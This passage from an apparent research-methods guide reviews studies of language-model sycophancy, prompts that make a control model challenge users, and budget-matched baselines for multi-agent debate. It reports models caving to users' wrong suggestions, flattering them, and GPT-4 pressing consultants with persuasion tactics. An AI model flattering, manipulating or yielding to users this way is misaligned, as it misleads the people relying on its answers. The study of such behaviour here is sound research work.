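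Subtraction also leaves a subtler problem. An unsure model may stick to its answer when nobody comments but drop it at the first sign of doubt. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how unsure models were before applying any pressure. They asked GPT-5.4 each multiple-choice question 50 times and calculated the entropy of its answers:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of the 50 replies that chose a given option, and the sum runs over all the options the model chose. H is 0 if every reply is the same and 1 if the replies split evenly between two options. The researchers then asked the model once more and suggested a wrong option that it had not just seen.

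On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched to the suggested answer 13.9% of the time when its 50 replies had all agreed and 29.9% when they had not. On economics questions, the rates were 5.5% and 21.9%. On medical diagnosis, uncertainty made little difference (16.6% and 18.1%). Guo and colleagues count a switch as pure sycophancy only at zero entropy, when all 50 replies had agreed. This measure gives lower rates of sycophancy than the usual tests, but the rates are still above zero.

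Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern in Sonnet 5. The opposing opinion moved its verdict by 92 points on the ten stories where its earlier verdicts were most divided, and by 17.5 points on the stories where all 21 earlier verdicts agreed. Twenty-one matching verdicts don't prove that the model was certain, since a model with a 13% chance of giving the other verdict each time would still match on all 21 about one time in twenty.

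Uncertainty at most partly justifies a model's agreeing with the user. An unsure model has some reason to consider a user's suggestion, but a suggestion without an argument is weak evidence, and a useful adviser would admit to being unsure before changing its answer. Teams that test a control should include questions that are easy for the model and ones that are hard for it, and report the results separately. An average over mostly easy questions will understate how often the model agrees with the user on the contested topics that trials of reasoning tend to use.

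### Right answers lost and wrong answers repaired

Changing an answer can also improve it. *Certainty robustness* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes when a user asks "Are you sure?": the model keeps a right answer, drops a right answer, corrects a wrong one, or repeats a wrong one. SycEval calls changes from right to wrong *regressive* and changes from wrong to right *progressive*. Most of the changes counted in its overall sycophancy rate of about 58% were progressive, according to *PARROT* (2025), so a reader who saw only the total might have mistaken many useful corrections for faults.

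Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, combines the two kinds of change in a simple rule. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *k* the share of right answers that the model abandons after an objection, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The objection then changes accuracy by:

(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

The first term is the gain from correcting wrong answers, and the second is the loss from abandoning right ones. Setting the result to zero shows that objections help whenever *a* is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*). Objections are riskier for a more accurate model because it has more right answers to lose.

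Lee tested four small open models with the objection "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?". Qwen3-4B started with 66% of its answers right. When its replies could run to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 5.7 points. When Lee cut replies off at 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The short limit mostly prevented the model from finding its errors. A research team that caps the length of a control's replies, perhaps to match the protocol's cost, could weaken the control in the same way.

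The same difference shows up in larger models. When Huang and Zhang replaced the moral stories with arithmetic, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones, by 51 points under an opposing opinion and 65 under a mild objection. It usually responded to pressure by redoing the calculation. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones under the opposing opinion, by 16.5 points, and mostly did so without any visible calculation. Measuring only how often each model changed its answer would class both models' behaviour as sycophancy, though Sonnet 4.6 was doing roughly what a user would want.

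### Why resistance alone is the wrong target

Suppose a team is choosing a control from three models and runs 200 scripted dialogues with each. In 100 of them, the model's first answer is right and the user makes a bad objection. In the other 100, the first answer is wrong and the user makes a valid objection that points to the right one. The invented results are:

| Model | Bad objections it yields to | Valid objections it accepts | Right answers at the end |
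|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 40 | 90 | 60 + 90 = 150 |
| Stubborn | 5 | 30 | 95 + 30 = 125 |
| Good challenger | 8 | 85 | 92 + 85 = 177 |

If the team runs only the bad objections, as many sycophancy tests do, the stubborn model ranks first, even though it ends with the fewest right answers, 25 fewer than the default model that the team wanted to improve on. Ranking by the lowest overall rate of change also puts the stubborn model first, at 17.5%, compared with 46.5% for the challenger and 65% for the default model. The gap between the two columns is a better measure, because a model that distinguishes good objections from bad ones will have a large gap. The gap is 77 points for the challenger, 50 for the default model and 25 for the stubborn model.

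The ranking depends somewhat on how often users' objections are valid. If a share *v* of all objections are valid, the percentage of right answers at the end is 60 + 30*v* for the default model, 95 − 65*v* for the stubborn one and 92 − 7*v* for the challenger. The stubborn model does best when fewer than about 5% of objections are valid, the challenger when between about 5% and 86% are, and the default model when more than about 86% are. A team that can roughly estimate *v* for its participants can put that estimate into these formulas.

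Real models also show this trade-off. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added a suggested answer to factual questions, attributed either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as an expert or textbook. In half the cases, the suggestion was right and the model's own answer had been wrong. Opus 5 adopted only 21% of the user's suggestions, against 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also adopted only 27% of the trustworthy source's suggestions, against 98% for Sonnet 5. This suggests that part of Opus 5's resistance to the user's suggestions is a general reluctance to revise its answers, so its lower rate of agreement with the user doesn't by itself make it the better control. These rates combine right and wrong suggestions, so they can't be added directly to the table above.

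Shapira and colleagues think that the two behaviours have a common source, a general tendency to take up whatever information appears in a conversation. They found that agreement hardly dropped when they told models that only a private grader, rather than the user, would see the answer. If models agreed mainly to please the user, a clear drop would be expected. The explanation fits the effect of instructions against sycophancy, which mentioned only the user but also made models less willing to accept the trustworthy source.

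Training can also make models less likely to correct their mistakes. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to keep right answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned right answers 33 points less often, but it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown real evidence. Training on both skills together reduced the problem but did not remove it.

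*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in six methods for making models less likely to follow other models (in a separate study, models were more easily misled than corrected by other models). Models resisted the group best when they could check the answer themselves, much as Sonnet 4.6 did by redoing its arithmetic. The problem is therefore harder in trials about values or policy, where a model has no calculation to redo.

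### A model that defended its answers

GPT-4 has also stuck to its recommendations when real users challenged them. Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and colleagues followed 72 employees of the Boston Consulting Group who used it to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies when the consultants questioned its suggestions or asked it to justify them. According to Walsh in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, GPT-4 first added statistics and other material that supported its original recommendation. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the recommendation. When questioned further, it used a wider mixture of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user.

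This is surprising because models of that generation were known for backing down when challenged. The type of challenge may partly explain it. The consultants often asked the model to clarify or justify its answer, which invites it to defend that answer, whereas in most scripted tests the user says the model is wrong or suggests another answer. Business recommendations also leave more room for argument than multiple-choice questions.

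GPT-4 could sound agreeable even when it kept its recommendation, as in a reply that told a consultant "You are correct in your assessment". Lee found that OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its replies to an objection with a concession but abandoned only 20% of its right answers. Counting phrases such as "you're right" would overstate how often either model gave in, so a team checking its control has to look at whether the recommendation changed.

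The consultants' experience is a warning for anyone designing a control that argues back, because a model can push hard against a user without testing its own answer. But Walsh doesn't say how many of the consultants' challenges were justified, so we can't tell how often GPT-4 should have changed its answer.

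## How to instruct a control model to challenge the user

One way to make a control model challenge the user could be to tell it not to be sycophantic. This instruction often helps, but less than one might hope, and it can make the model's other answers worse. Researchers have also tried prompts that change how the model reads the user's claim, what role it plays, or how much it reasons before answering. Most of these experiments measured only how often the model agreed with the user, so a prompt that made the model stubborn would have scored well.

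### Telling the model not to agree

Shapira and colleagues tested a "reflective" and an "assertive" *system prompt* (standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts) against sycophancy. Without either prompt, Llama 3.1 8B adopted the user's wrong suggestion 57% of the time. The reflective prompt cut this to 22% and the assertive one to 43%. When the user also argued for the wrong answer, the rate without either prompt was 90%. The reflective prompt cut that only to 79%, and the assertive one made no difference.

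The reflective prompt also lowered Llama's score on trivia questions from 62% to 37%. With Qwen2.5 7B, both prompts roughly halved the trivia score but barely reduced agreement. These are small, old models, and larger ones may lose less accuracy. But recent GPT and Claude models also became less likely to accept a trustworthy source, and this drop was closely correlated (0.87) with the drop in agreement with the user.

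Another side effect is hedging, and a control that becomes vague whenever the user holds an opinion doesn't challenge the user. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), an instruction against sycophancy cut the rate of errors that matched the user's false belief by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning switched off, it also changed DeepSeek's answer from correct to uncertain in 21.8% of cases and Doubao's in 20.9%.

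Sometimes the instruction has no measurable effect. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, the share of right answers that it abandoned went from 7.9% to 7.3%. Replies in that test were limited to 96 tokens, which left the model little room to look for a reason. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested nine open models. An instruction to judge independently tended to reduce agreement, but answers to open-ended requests for advice stayed highly agreeable under most wordings. Such requests are probably closer than trivia questions to what people type in a trial.

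### Turning statements into questions

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found a more effective instruction. In *Ask Don't Tell*, they wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships and health, then reworded each as a statement, a belief ("I believe that…") and a conviction ("I am convinced that…"). GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in 150 to 200 words, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to the questions scored near zero. Replies to the other forms scored higher, and the scores rose as the user sounded more certain.

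The researchers then told the models to turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. They compared this with an instruction to respond "without being sycophantic", and with a neutral prompt with the same steps and length limit. Relative to the neutral prompt, the plain instruction cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by a factor of about 1.9, and rewording the statement as a question cut them by about 2.6. When a separate model did the rewording and the answering model saw only the question, the factor was about 5.4. That version needs an extra model call, which matters if the team is matching budgets.

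These factors are large partly because the scores started low, with a median of 1 out of 15. Each conversation lasted a single turn, and the questions had no right answers, so the experiment could not show whether accuracy suffered. Dubois and colleagues also warn that automatic rewording can subtly change what a user meant, particularly on medical topics.

### Third-person framing

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) gave each model a side on one of 100 issues in the debate part of SYCON-Bench. The user then disagreed four times in identical words, without giving a reason. One prompt told the model that it was "Andrew", an independent thinker who values honesty, and asked for Andrew's opinion. The table shows how long each model kept to its side on average, out of a maximum of five turns.

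| Model | Plain prompt | Instruction against sycophancy | "Andrew" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 1.32 | 4.02 | 3.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 1.76 | 4.56 | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.40 | 4.70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4.74 | 4.75 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 4.86 | 4.83 | 4.91 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 63.8% is Qwen2.5 7B's gain of 3.19 turns divided by the maximum of five. The stronger models had little room to improve, and the differences between prompts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be due to chance. The prompts had no clear effect in another part of the benchmark, where users' questions contained false assumptions. That part may be more relevant to a trial, because participants will have false assumptions of their own.

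The debate task also rewards a model for never changing its position. Hong and colleagues did not give the user any good arguments, so it is unknown whether "Andrew" would have accepted one. Another technique is to rewrite the user's statements in the third person, but when Dubois and colleagues changed "I believe" to "the user believes", sycophancy fell by less than it did with the plain instruction.

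### Reasoning, roles and clarifying questions

Models usually agree with the user less when they reason before answering. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models by suggesting wrong answers to them and having them either answer at once or reason step by step first. On questions the model otherwise answered correctly, reasoning cut the rate at which Qwen2.5 7B followed the user from 38% to 8%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 51% to 25%, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 8% to 17%. On questions of opinion, models that still agreed tended to list only the advantages of the user's choice, which a reader could easily mistake for independent analysis.

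The evidence on roles is less direct. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models a description of the user's age, job and personality. When users asked for personal advice, models with this description questioned the user's framing more often than those without it. In debates, where the model acted as a peer, the description made models more open to the user's position. But the two roles came with different tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that calling a model an "adviser" would make it firmer. Because personal information can change how a model responds to the user's views, a team should give both arms the same information, or switch off the model's memory of earlier conversations in both.

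A control can also ask questions before it answers. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short, vague prompts with two alternatives on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. One was a checklist prompt that specified the model's role, the context and the format of the answer. In the other, the model first asked one to three clarifying questions. On an eight-point scale of answer quality, vague prompts averaged 5.67, clarifying questions 6.67 and checklists 7.50. Clarifying questions nearly doubled the number of turns, and Grok's final answers after them sometimes strayed from the task. The study was small and did not measure agreement, but it suggests that a protocol could beat a bare chat window simply because its instructions spell out the task.

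### A specimen prompt

The following example prompt for the town study draws on these results. A team would have to test it before relying on it.

> When the user states an opinion or a plan, ask for their reasons before you comment on it. Then treat the claim as an open question and give the strongest objection to it. If you find no serious objection, tell the user that they are right and explain why. Change your position only if the user offers a reason or evidence that is new to the conversation, or finds a mistake in what you wrote, and say what changed your mind. Do not change it because the user repeats a claim, sounds confident or gets irritated. After four rounds, stop objecting, say what you and the user still disagree about, and help with whatever they ask for.

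**Ask for reasons.** An objection is more useful if it addresses the user's reasons, and the model can't recognise a new reason later unless it knows the old ones. This instruction adds a turn to the conversation. It could also backfire, since Llama 3.1 8B followed wrong suggestions more often when they came with an argument. But in Kim and Khashabi's experiment, bare assertions overturned more right answers than full arguments did, so the team should test its own model with both.

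**Give the strongest objection.** Asking for one objection discourages a long list of weak ones, which users may skim. It also addresses the one-sided reasoning that Feng and colleagues found, because the model has to write at least one point against the user's view. Telling the model to treat the claim as an open question uses the rewording from *Ask Don't Tell* without a second model call.

**The instructions should tell the model to say so when the user is right.** Otherwise, a model told to object will find something to object to. The town study has no answer key, so "right" there can only mean that the model found no objection serious enough to change the recommendation.

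**The control should concede only for a new reason, and name it.** A persona in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) tells the model to keep its position under pushback if it believes it is correct, but does not mention new evidence. The "Objective" prompt in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tells the model that a more forceful assertion isn't new evidence and that it should update for a genuine reason. This is better for a control because participants sometimes have good reasons. A prompt in *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) goes too far by telling the model to be sceptical of anything that comes directly from the user, which in a trial would include every good argument a participant makes.

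Models may already discount evidence from users. Ma and colleagues gave four small models a note containing the evidence they needed to correct a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 61% of its wrong answers when the note appeared as a reference and 54% when the user presented the same text as their own view. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 54% and 40%. A pilot should therefore include good evidence in the user's own words. If the model names its reason for changing an answer, a coder can check whether the user really gave that reason, though this can't prove that the reason caused the change.

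**The control should stop after four rounds.** This limit matches the length of the "argue with me" dialogue and keeps the control from badgering people. Models can lose count, so it is safer for the software to count the rounds and send the instruction to stop.

### Equal effort on both prompts

Suppose the team in the town study revised only the prompts for its dialogue, and the number of correct answers varied between wordings of a prompt with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the team tried 20 wordings and could identify the best, that wording would beat the average one by about 1.87 × 2 = 3.7 points. A control prompt written once would, on average, score the same as the average wording. In the four-arm example, the protocol's structure added only 3 points, so unequal revision alone could produce a gap of that size. If the team tried five wordings for each arm, both would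 gain about 2.3 points and the advantage would cancel, provided that wording matters equally in both. Pilot data are noisy, so real gains would be smaller.

The team should set the number of revision rounds in advance and give both prompts the same number. It should revise both using the same pilot participants or test conversations and the same measure of success. That measure should be the trial's main outcome, such as correct answers, not the lowest rate of agreement with the user. A colleague who wants the control to win would be a good choice to revise the control prompt. The team can then compare both final prompts with default chat on new pilot data, since the chosen wordings' scores on the old data are partly luck.

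Before the first participant arrives, the team should freeze both prompts and deposit them in a date-stamped archive. Publishing the prompts in full matters more than describing them, because small changes in wording had large effects in several of the experiments above. The published record should include the model's exact version and settings, any hidden text that the software adds during the conversation, and a log of revisions. If a fault forces a change during the trial, the team should report the date of the change and the results before and after it.

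Both arms also need the same model version. Ghosh kept one version of each model throughout and recorded the date of every run. If a version is retired during a longer trial, the team should switch both arms on the same day and report the results for each version separately. Recruiting both arms at the same time protects the comparison against unannounced updates.

When the claim concerns structure, the two assistants should be similar in reply length and in the time people spend with them. Dubois and colleagues asked every model for 150 to 200 words, which is safer than cutting replies off. Lee found that even with a limit of 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 39% of its right answers when the limit cut its reply short, compared with 12% when it finished. Harder questions may have caused both the long replies and the abandoned answers, but a team can avoid the problem by asking for short answers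 and setting the technical limit much higher. It should also report the actual word counts and minutes, since people will spend more time with one assistant than the other regardless of the instructions.

### Checking real transcripts

A prompt can work in a pilot and fail with participants. A *manipulation check* measures whether each arm behaved as the design intended, and here it requires reading a random sample of the trial's conversations. Coders who don't know the results, and as far as possible don't know which arm a conversation came from, can record:

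- whether the assistant asked for reasons before commenting
- whether it raised a serious objection
- whether the user then offered anything new
- whether the assistant's position changed, and what reason it named

Coders have to compare the model's positions before and after the user objects, not count polite phrases. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) uses separate labels for what happens to a claim and how the reply treats the user. In one of its examples, a model answers a doubter with "You are right!", repeats its claim that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and then apologises for the error.

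A team should report its results as rates with clear denominators. For example, it might report that the control changed its position after 24 of 300 objections that contained nothing new, and that default chat did so after 120 of 300. The team should give the same figures for objections that contained a good reason, so that readers can compare the two rates.

Another model can code far more transcripts than people can, but its accuracy depends on the task. Hong and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human coders 98% of the time about whether a model had kept its side in a debate, but 81% of the time about whether a reply had corrected a false assumption. Huang and colleagues found 86% agreement between their model judge and human labels on 500 advice replies. A team should check its judge against human labels on its own transcripts, including some from each arm, because a judge that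 makes more mistakes in one arm would distort the comparison between arms.

If the check fails, the team should not drop the participants whose assistant didn't follow its instructions. Stubborn or persuasive users are more likely to make the control give in, so removing their conversations would leave different kinds of people in the two arms. The team should keep everyone in the main analysis and report that the trial compared the protocol with a weaker control than planned.

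### When the challenging control goes wrong

**The control may object to everything.** Instructions against sycophancy can make a model more negative in general. With Shapira and colleagues' reflective prompt, Llama's rate of positive feedback on users' arguments fell from 55% to 14%. That measure doesn't account for the quality of the arguments, so some of the drop may have been justified. A trial whose questions have known answers should report how often the control objected to participants who were right, and how many of them then switched to a wrong answer. In a trial about policy, coders can rate whether each objection was serious, and the team can test the control in scripted conversations where the user makes a strong case.

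**The control's challenges fade as the conversation goes on.** An average over the whole conversation can hide this. For example, premature agreement could rise from 4% of objections in the first round to 20% in the fourth and still average about 12%. The team should report the rate for each round, along with the number of conversations still going, because the users who remain may be the most stubborn. Personal stories from the user are a particular risk. In Kelley and Riedl's ten-round debates between two copies of one model, the defender abandoned its position more often when the challenger drew on invented personal experience. *TRUTH DECAY* tested a possible remedy, which is to put a short instruction before every follow-up message instead of only at the start. If the control gets these reminders, the protocol should be allowed them too, and the team should publish the text.

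People may leave a control that challenges them, and the result then depends on how the team treats their missing answers. Suppose each arm has 500 people. Everyone finishes the protocol and 66% answer correctly, but 100 people leave the challenging control, and 63% of the remaining 400 are right. Among people who finished, the protocol leads by 3 points. If everyone who left counts as wrong, the control's score falls to 50.4% and the lead grows to 15.6 points. If half of them would have been right, as in the group without AI, the lead is 5.6 points. The simplest protection is to let people close the chat and still submit an answer. The team should report how many people stopped chatting and how many left the study, by arm and by round. The main comparison should include everyone, under more than one assumption about the missing answers.

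**The control can turn into the protocol.** The specimen prompt already includes much of the "argue with me" dialogue, such as the strongest objection and the four rounds. It lacks the dialogue's fixed sequence and its separate model calls for listing, choosing and wording objections. If the team added those during revision, the trial would compare the protocol with itself. To prevent this, the team should write down before the pilot which features make up the idea under test, and keep them out of the control. A word limit on the control prompt also helps. The final report should list each arm's features, including any that the control gained during revision. If a paragraph of ordinary instructions then does as well as the protocol, and the trial was large enough to rule out a useful difference, people can use the paragraph instead.

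## Experiments between models when the baseline is strengthened

Strengthening the baseline is easy when a study has no human participants, because researchers only have to run the models again. Several teams have retested methods that had looked good against a plain answer from a default model, this time giving the baseline as much computation as the new method, an equally careful prompt, or an equally large change to its input. Most of the advantages shrank or disappeared, but a few remained.

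### Multi-agent debate and majority vote

In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model, called agents, exchange answers to a question. The usual version comes from a 2023 paper by Yilun Du and colleagues. In the first round, each agent answers alone. In each later round, it reads the other agents' full answers and answers again. The most common answer after the last round becomes the group's answer. Unlike judged debate, this method has no outside judge to decide who argued best. With three agents and three rounds, it uses nine replies per question.

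In a *majority vote*, one model instead uses the nine replies to answer the question nine times without seeing its other attempts, and the most common answer wins. The attempts differ because chat models choose their words partly at random.

Voting raises accuracy by itself on many questions. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The chance that at least five of nine attempts are right is:

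Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 5 to 9, or about 73%

Here C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of nine. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to 27%. With more than two options, the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong answer, so voting can help even on questions the model usually gets wrong.

Multi-agent debate ends in a vote, so it gets much of the benefit of voting even if the agents' arguments are worthless. Comparing debate with a single answer therefore can't show how much the arguments contributed.

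### Equal computation

Du and colleagues compared debate with a majority vote of only three answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 with the same prompts. They used all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the original had used 100. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, a vote of three 82.5%, and debate, which used nine replies, 83.0%. A vote of nine, which used as many replies as debate, reached 88.2%, 5.2 points higher than debate.

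That result comes from one test of one model, GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran the same kind of comparison in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* on 23 open models from eleven families, with 100 questions per test. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
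| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Most models already got nearly all the arithmetic right. On the other three tests, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points. The vote of nine did about as well as debate on school maths and academic questions, and 2.3 points better on commonsense questions. The gain on academic questions splits in the same way as the gain in the town study:

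76.5 − 69.9 = (76.5 − 76.8) + (76.8 − 69.9), or 6.6 = −0.3 + 6.9

Voting accounts for all of it, and the exchange of arguments adds nothing measurable.

When agents exchanged answers, they corrected a wrong one in 7.6% of cases and abandoned a right one in 4.0%. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% when the agents first read each other's answers, and stayed within half a point of that through three more rounds. But each round requires three more replies, and voting with the same number of replies produced at least as many right answers.

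These are small models, chosen partly because the strongest models already get so many of these questions right that no method could improve their scores much. The results therefore don't settle what happens with the strongest models on questions that are still hard for them.

### Matching budgets in practice

Debate costs more than voting when each side produces nine replies, because debating agents also have to read each other's replies. Ferreira and colleagues found that the two methods wrote about the same number of tokens (a ratio of 1.06), but debate used 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long. If reading and writing a token cost the same, the debate budget would have paid for a vote of about 30 answers instead of nine. Reading is usually cheaper, so the real price difference is smaller. Matching the methods by number of replies still favours debate, which did not beat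 voting even with that advantage.

Technical limits can also bias a comparison that seems fair. Every model has a context window, which is the most text it can handle at once. A debate transcript grows with each round, and for five of the 23 models it exceeded the window. Those models returned empty answers, which the scoring counted as wrong. In the comparison that matched the random variation of the two methods, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points. The gap shrank to 0.06 points after the researchers reran the affected debates with a larger window.

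On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the software put the baseline at a disadvantage by capping some models' reasoning at 4,096 tokens. Single attempts often ended mid-calculation, whereas debating agents could adopt an answer a peer had already reached. Debate led by 3.2 points, though that could have been chance. With the cap raised to 40,960 tokens, debate scored 54.3% and voting 54.9%. A team should therefore count empty and cut-off replies in each condition before comparing accuracy.

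Majority vote is also limited as a baseline because it needs answers that can match exactly. Nine one-page recommendations on closing a main street have no most common answer. For the town study, a budget-matched control could write several replies and use one more call to choose or combine them. Ferreira and colleagues faced this problem when models wrote short biographies of computer scientists. Their baseline pooled the claims from nine independent biographies, and 64.6% of the claims that judges could check were correct, compared with 55.6% for debate. Part of that lead comes from the larger pool, since the debate score pooled only three biographies per person.

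### Revising alone

Debating agents get both each other's arguments and a second and third attempt at the question. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the two with teams of ten identical agents over three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent saw its own last answer and those of its nine teammates, with short explanations. In *isolated self-correction*, each agent got the same kind of request to revise and saw its own last answer, but nothing from its teammates. In a third condition, agents saw their teammates' reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions ended with a vote among the ten agents.

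The tests were GSM-Hard (GSM8K with large and unusual numbers) and five difficult subjects from MMLU. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Isolated self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
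| MMLU subjects, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU subjects, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU subjects, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Debate more than doubled Qwen's score on GSM-Hard compared with a single answer. It scored lower than isolated self-correction in all six comparisons, although the two Llama differences could be chance, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. When ten agents each read nine explanations in each of two rounds, the total is 180 readings per problem.

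The worst case is Ministral on GSM-Hard, with 48.3% for isolated self-correction and 20.7% for debate. The third condition helps to explain it:

48.3 − 20.7 = (48.3 − 31.3) + (31.3 − 20.7), or 27.6 = 17.0 + 10.6

Adding reasoning about other problems lowered Ministral's score by 17 points. Much of the harm from debate therefore came from the extra text, whatever its topic. On the same test, Qwen did better with unrelated reasoning than with debate. The unrelated reasoning was still competent arithmetic and may have shown the agents useful methods, but its better result makes it hard to attribute Qwen's gain from debate to the teammates' arguments.

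The success of isolated self-correction seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after it reviewed its own answers twice. Voting explains little of the difference, since a vote over Ministral's ten first answers scored only 27.7%. The instructions may explain more, since Bertalanič and Fortuna asked for at most four lines of working in the first round, and later rounds may have helped by giving the model more room to calculate.

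A token limit also affected the study's results. In a first run on the MMLU subjects, with 350 tokens per reply, Ministral scored 26.3 points lower in debate than in isolated self-correction, and 82% of its final debate replies were cut off before giving an answer. With 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3.3 points. The GSM-Hard results use the 350-token limit, but fewer than 1% of those answers were unreadable.

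### Agents that agree too soon

Models can defer to each other much as they defer to users, which weakens a vote because voting helps only if the voters' mistakes are at least partly independent. If nine agents are each right 60% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right 73% of the time. If they all copy one agent before voting, the vote is unanimous but right only 60% of the time. If they all copy the majority, the group is still right 73% of the time, but the debate has used extra compute without improving accuracy. Conformity therefore does the most harm when agents follow one early or confident agent.

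Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents agreed more but were less accurate when they could read each other's answers. On the MMLU subjects, an average of 90% of Qwen agents shared the most common answer after debate, compared with 82% after isolated self-correction, but the debating teams scored 6 points lower. This happened even though the debate prompt warned agents that their teammates might be wrong. Letting each agent see two teammates instead of nine did not change accuracy.

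The agents also got poor guidance about which teammates to trust. The prompt listed teammates in order of stated confidence, but on GSM-Hard, Qwen's agents reported an average confidence of 99.1 out of 100 when they were right and 97.6 when they were wrong.

The paper reports that Qwen's agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. But about 87% of those agents had agreed in the first round, before they saw anyone else's answer, so most of them probably had no different answer to abandon. The comparison with isolated self-correction is better evidence of conformity because it shows how much agreement develops without contact.

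Conformity doesn't explain the worst case either. On GSM-Hard, Ministral's agents abandoned right answers 70% of the time after reading their teammates' work, but they agreed with each other less after debate (42%) than after isolated self-correction (55%). The debate lost right answers that the team already had. Of the 100 problems that the team solved only when its agents worked alone, at least one agent had started with the right answer in 96, and a majority had in 56.

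Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, offer a general explanation of why early agreement hurts results. When two models disagree, at least one has usually noticed something the other missed, and the reasons they give can show which. Models that are trying to agree drop those reasons. In tests of consensus-seeking debate, pairs of different models looked for errors in a text and settled their disagreements largely without regard to which model was right. When one model was much stronger, the debate scored close to the average of the two because the stronger model gave up correct judgements.

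A high agreement rate could mean either that the agents found the answer or that they stopped looking for it, so here too researchers should report corrected and abandoned answers separately.

### Equal prompting

In a method with several steps, a later prompt may describe the task better than the baseline's prompt does. Huang and colleagues found a clear case in a published test of self-correction, where the task was to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't make clear that the passage had to use all of them, but the feedback step included an instruction to find missing words and add them. In the original results, coverage of the words rose from 44% to 67% after self-correction.

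Huang and colleagues added an instruction to the first prompt telling the model to include all the required words. GPT-3.5 then covered 81.8% of them in a single call. Running the original correction steps on these better drafts took up to seven calls and lowered coverage to 75.1%. The published gain credited to those steps had come from telling the model what the task was.

The same thing can happen with methods that use debate. In *Challenging SAMRE*, Burleigh re-tested Single Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE), a method for judging which of two chatbot answers is better. A model playing an advocate defends each answer, and a model playing a judge gives feedback and scores both. This repeats for up to four rounds, stopping early if two rounds in a row favour the same answer. The original paper reported gains of about 6% to 8% over a baseline in which the judge scored the answers once,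 without advocates.

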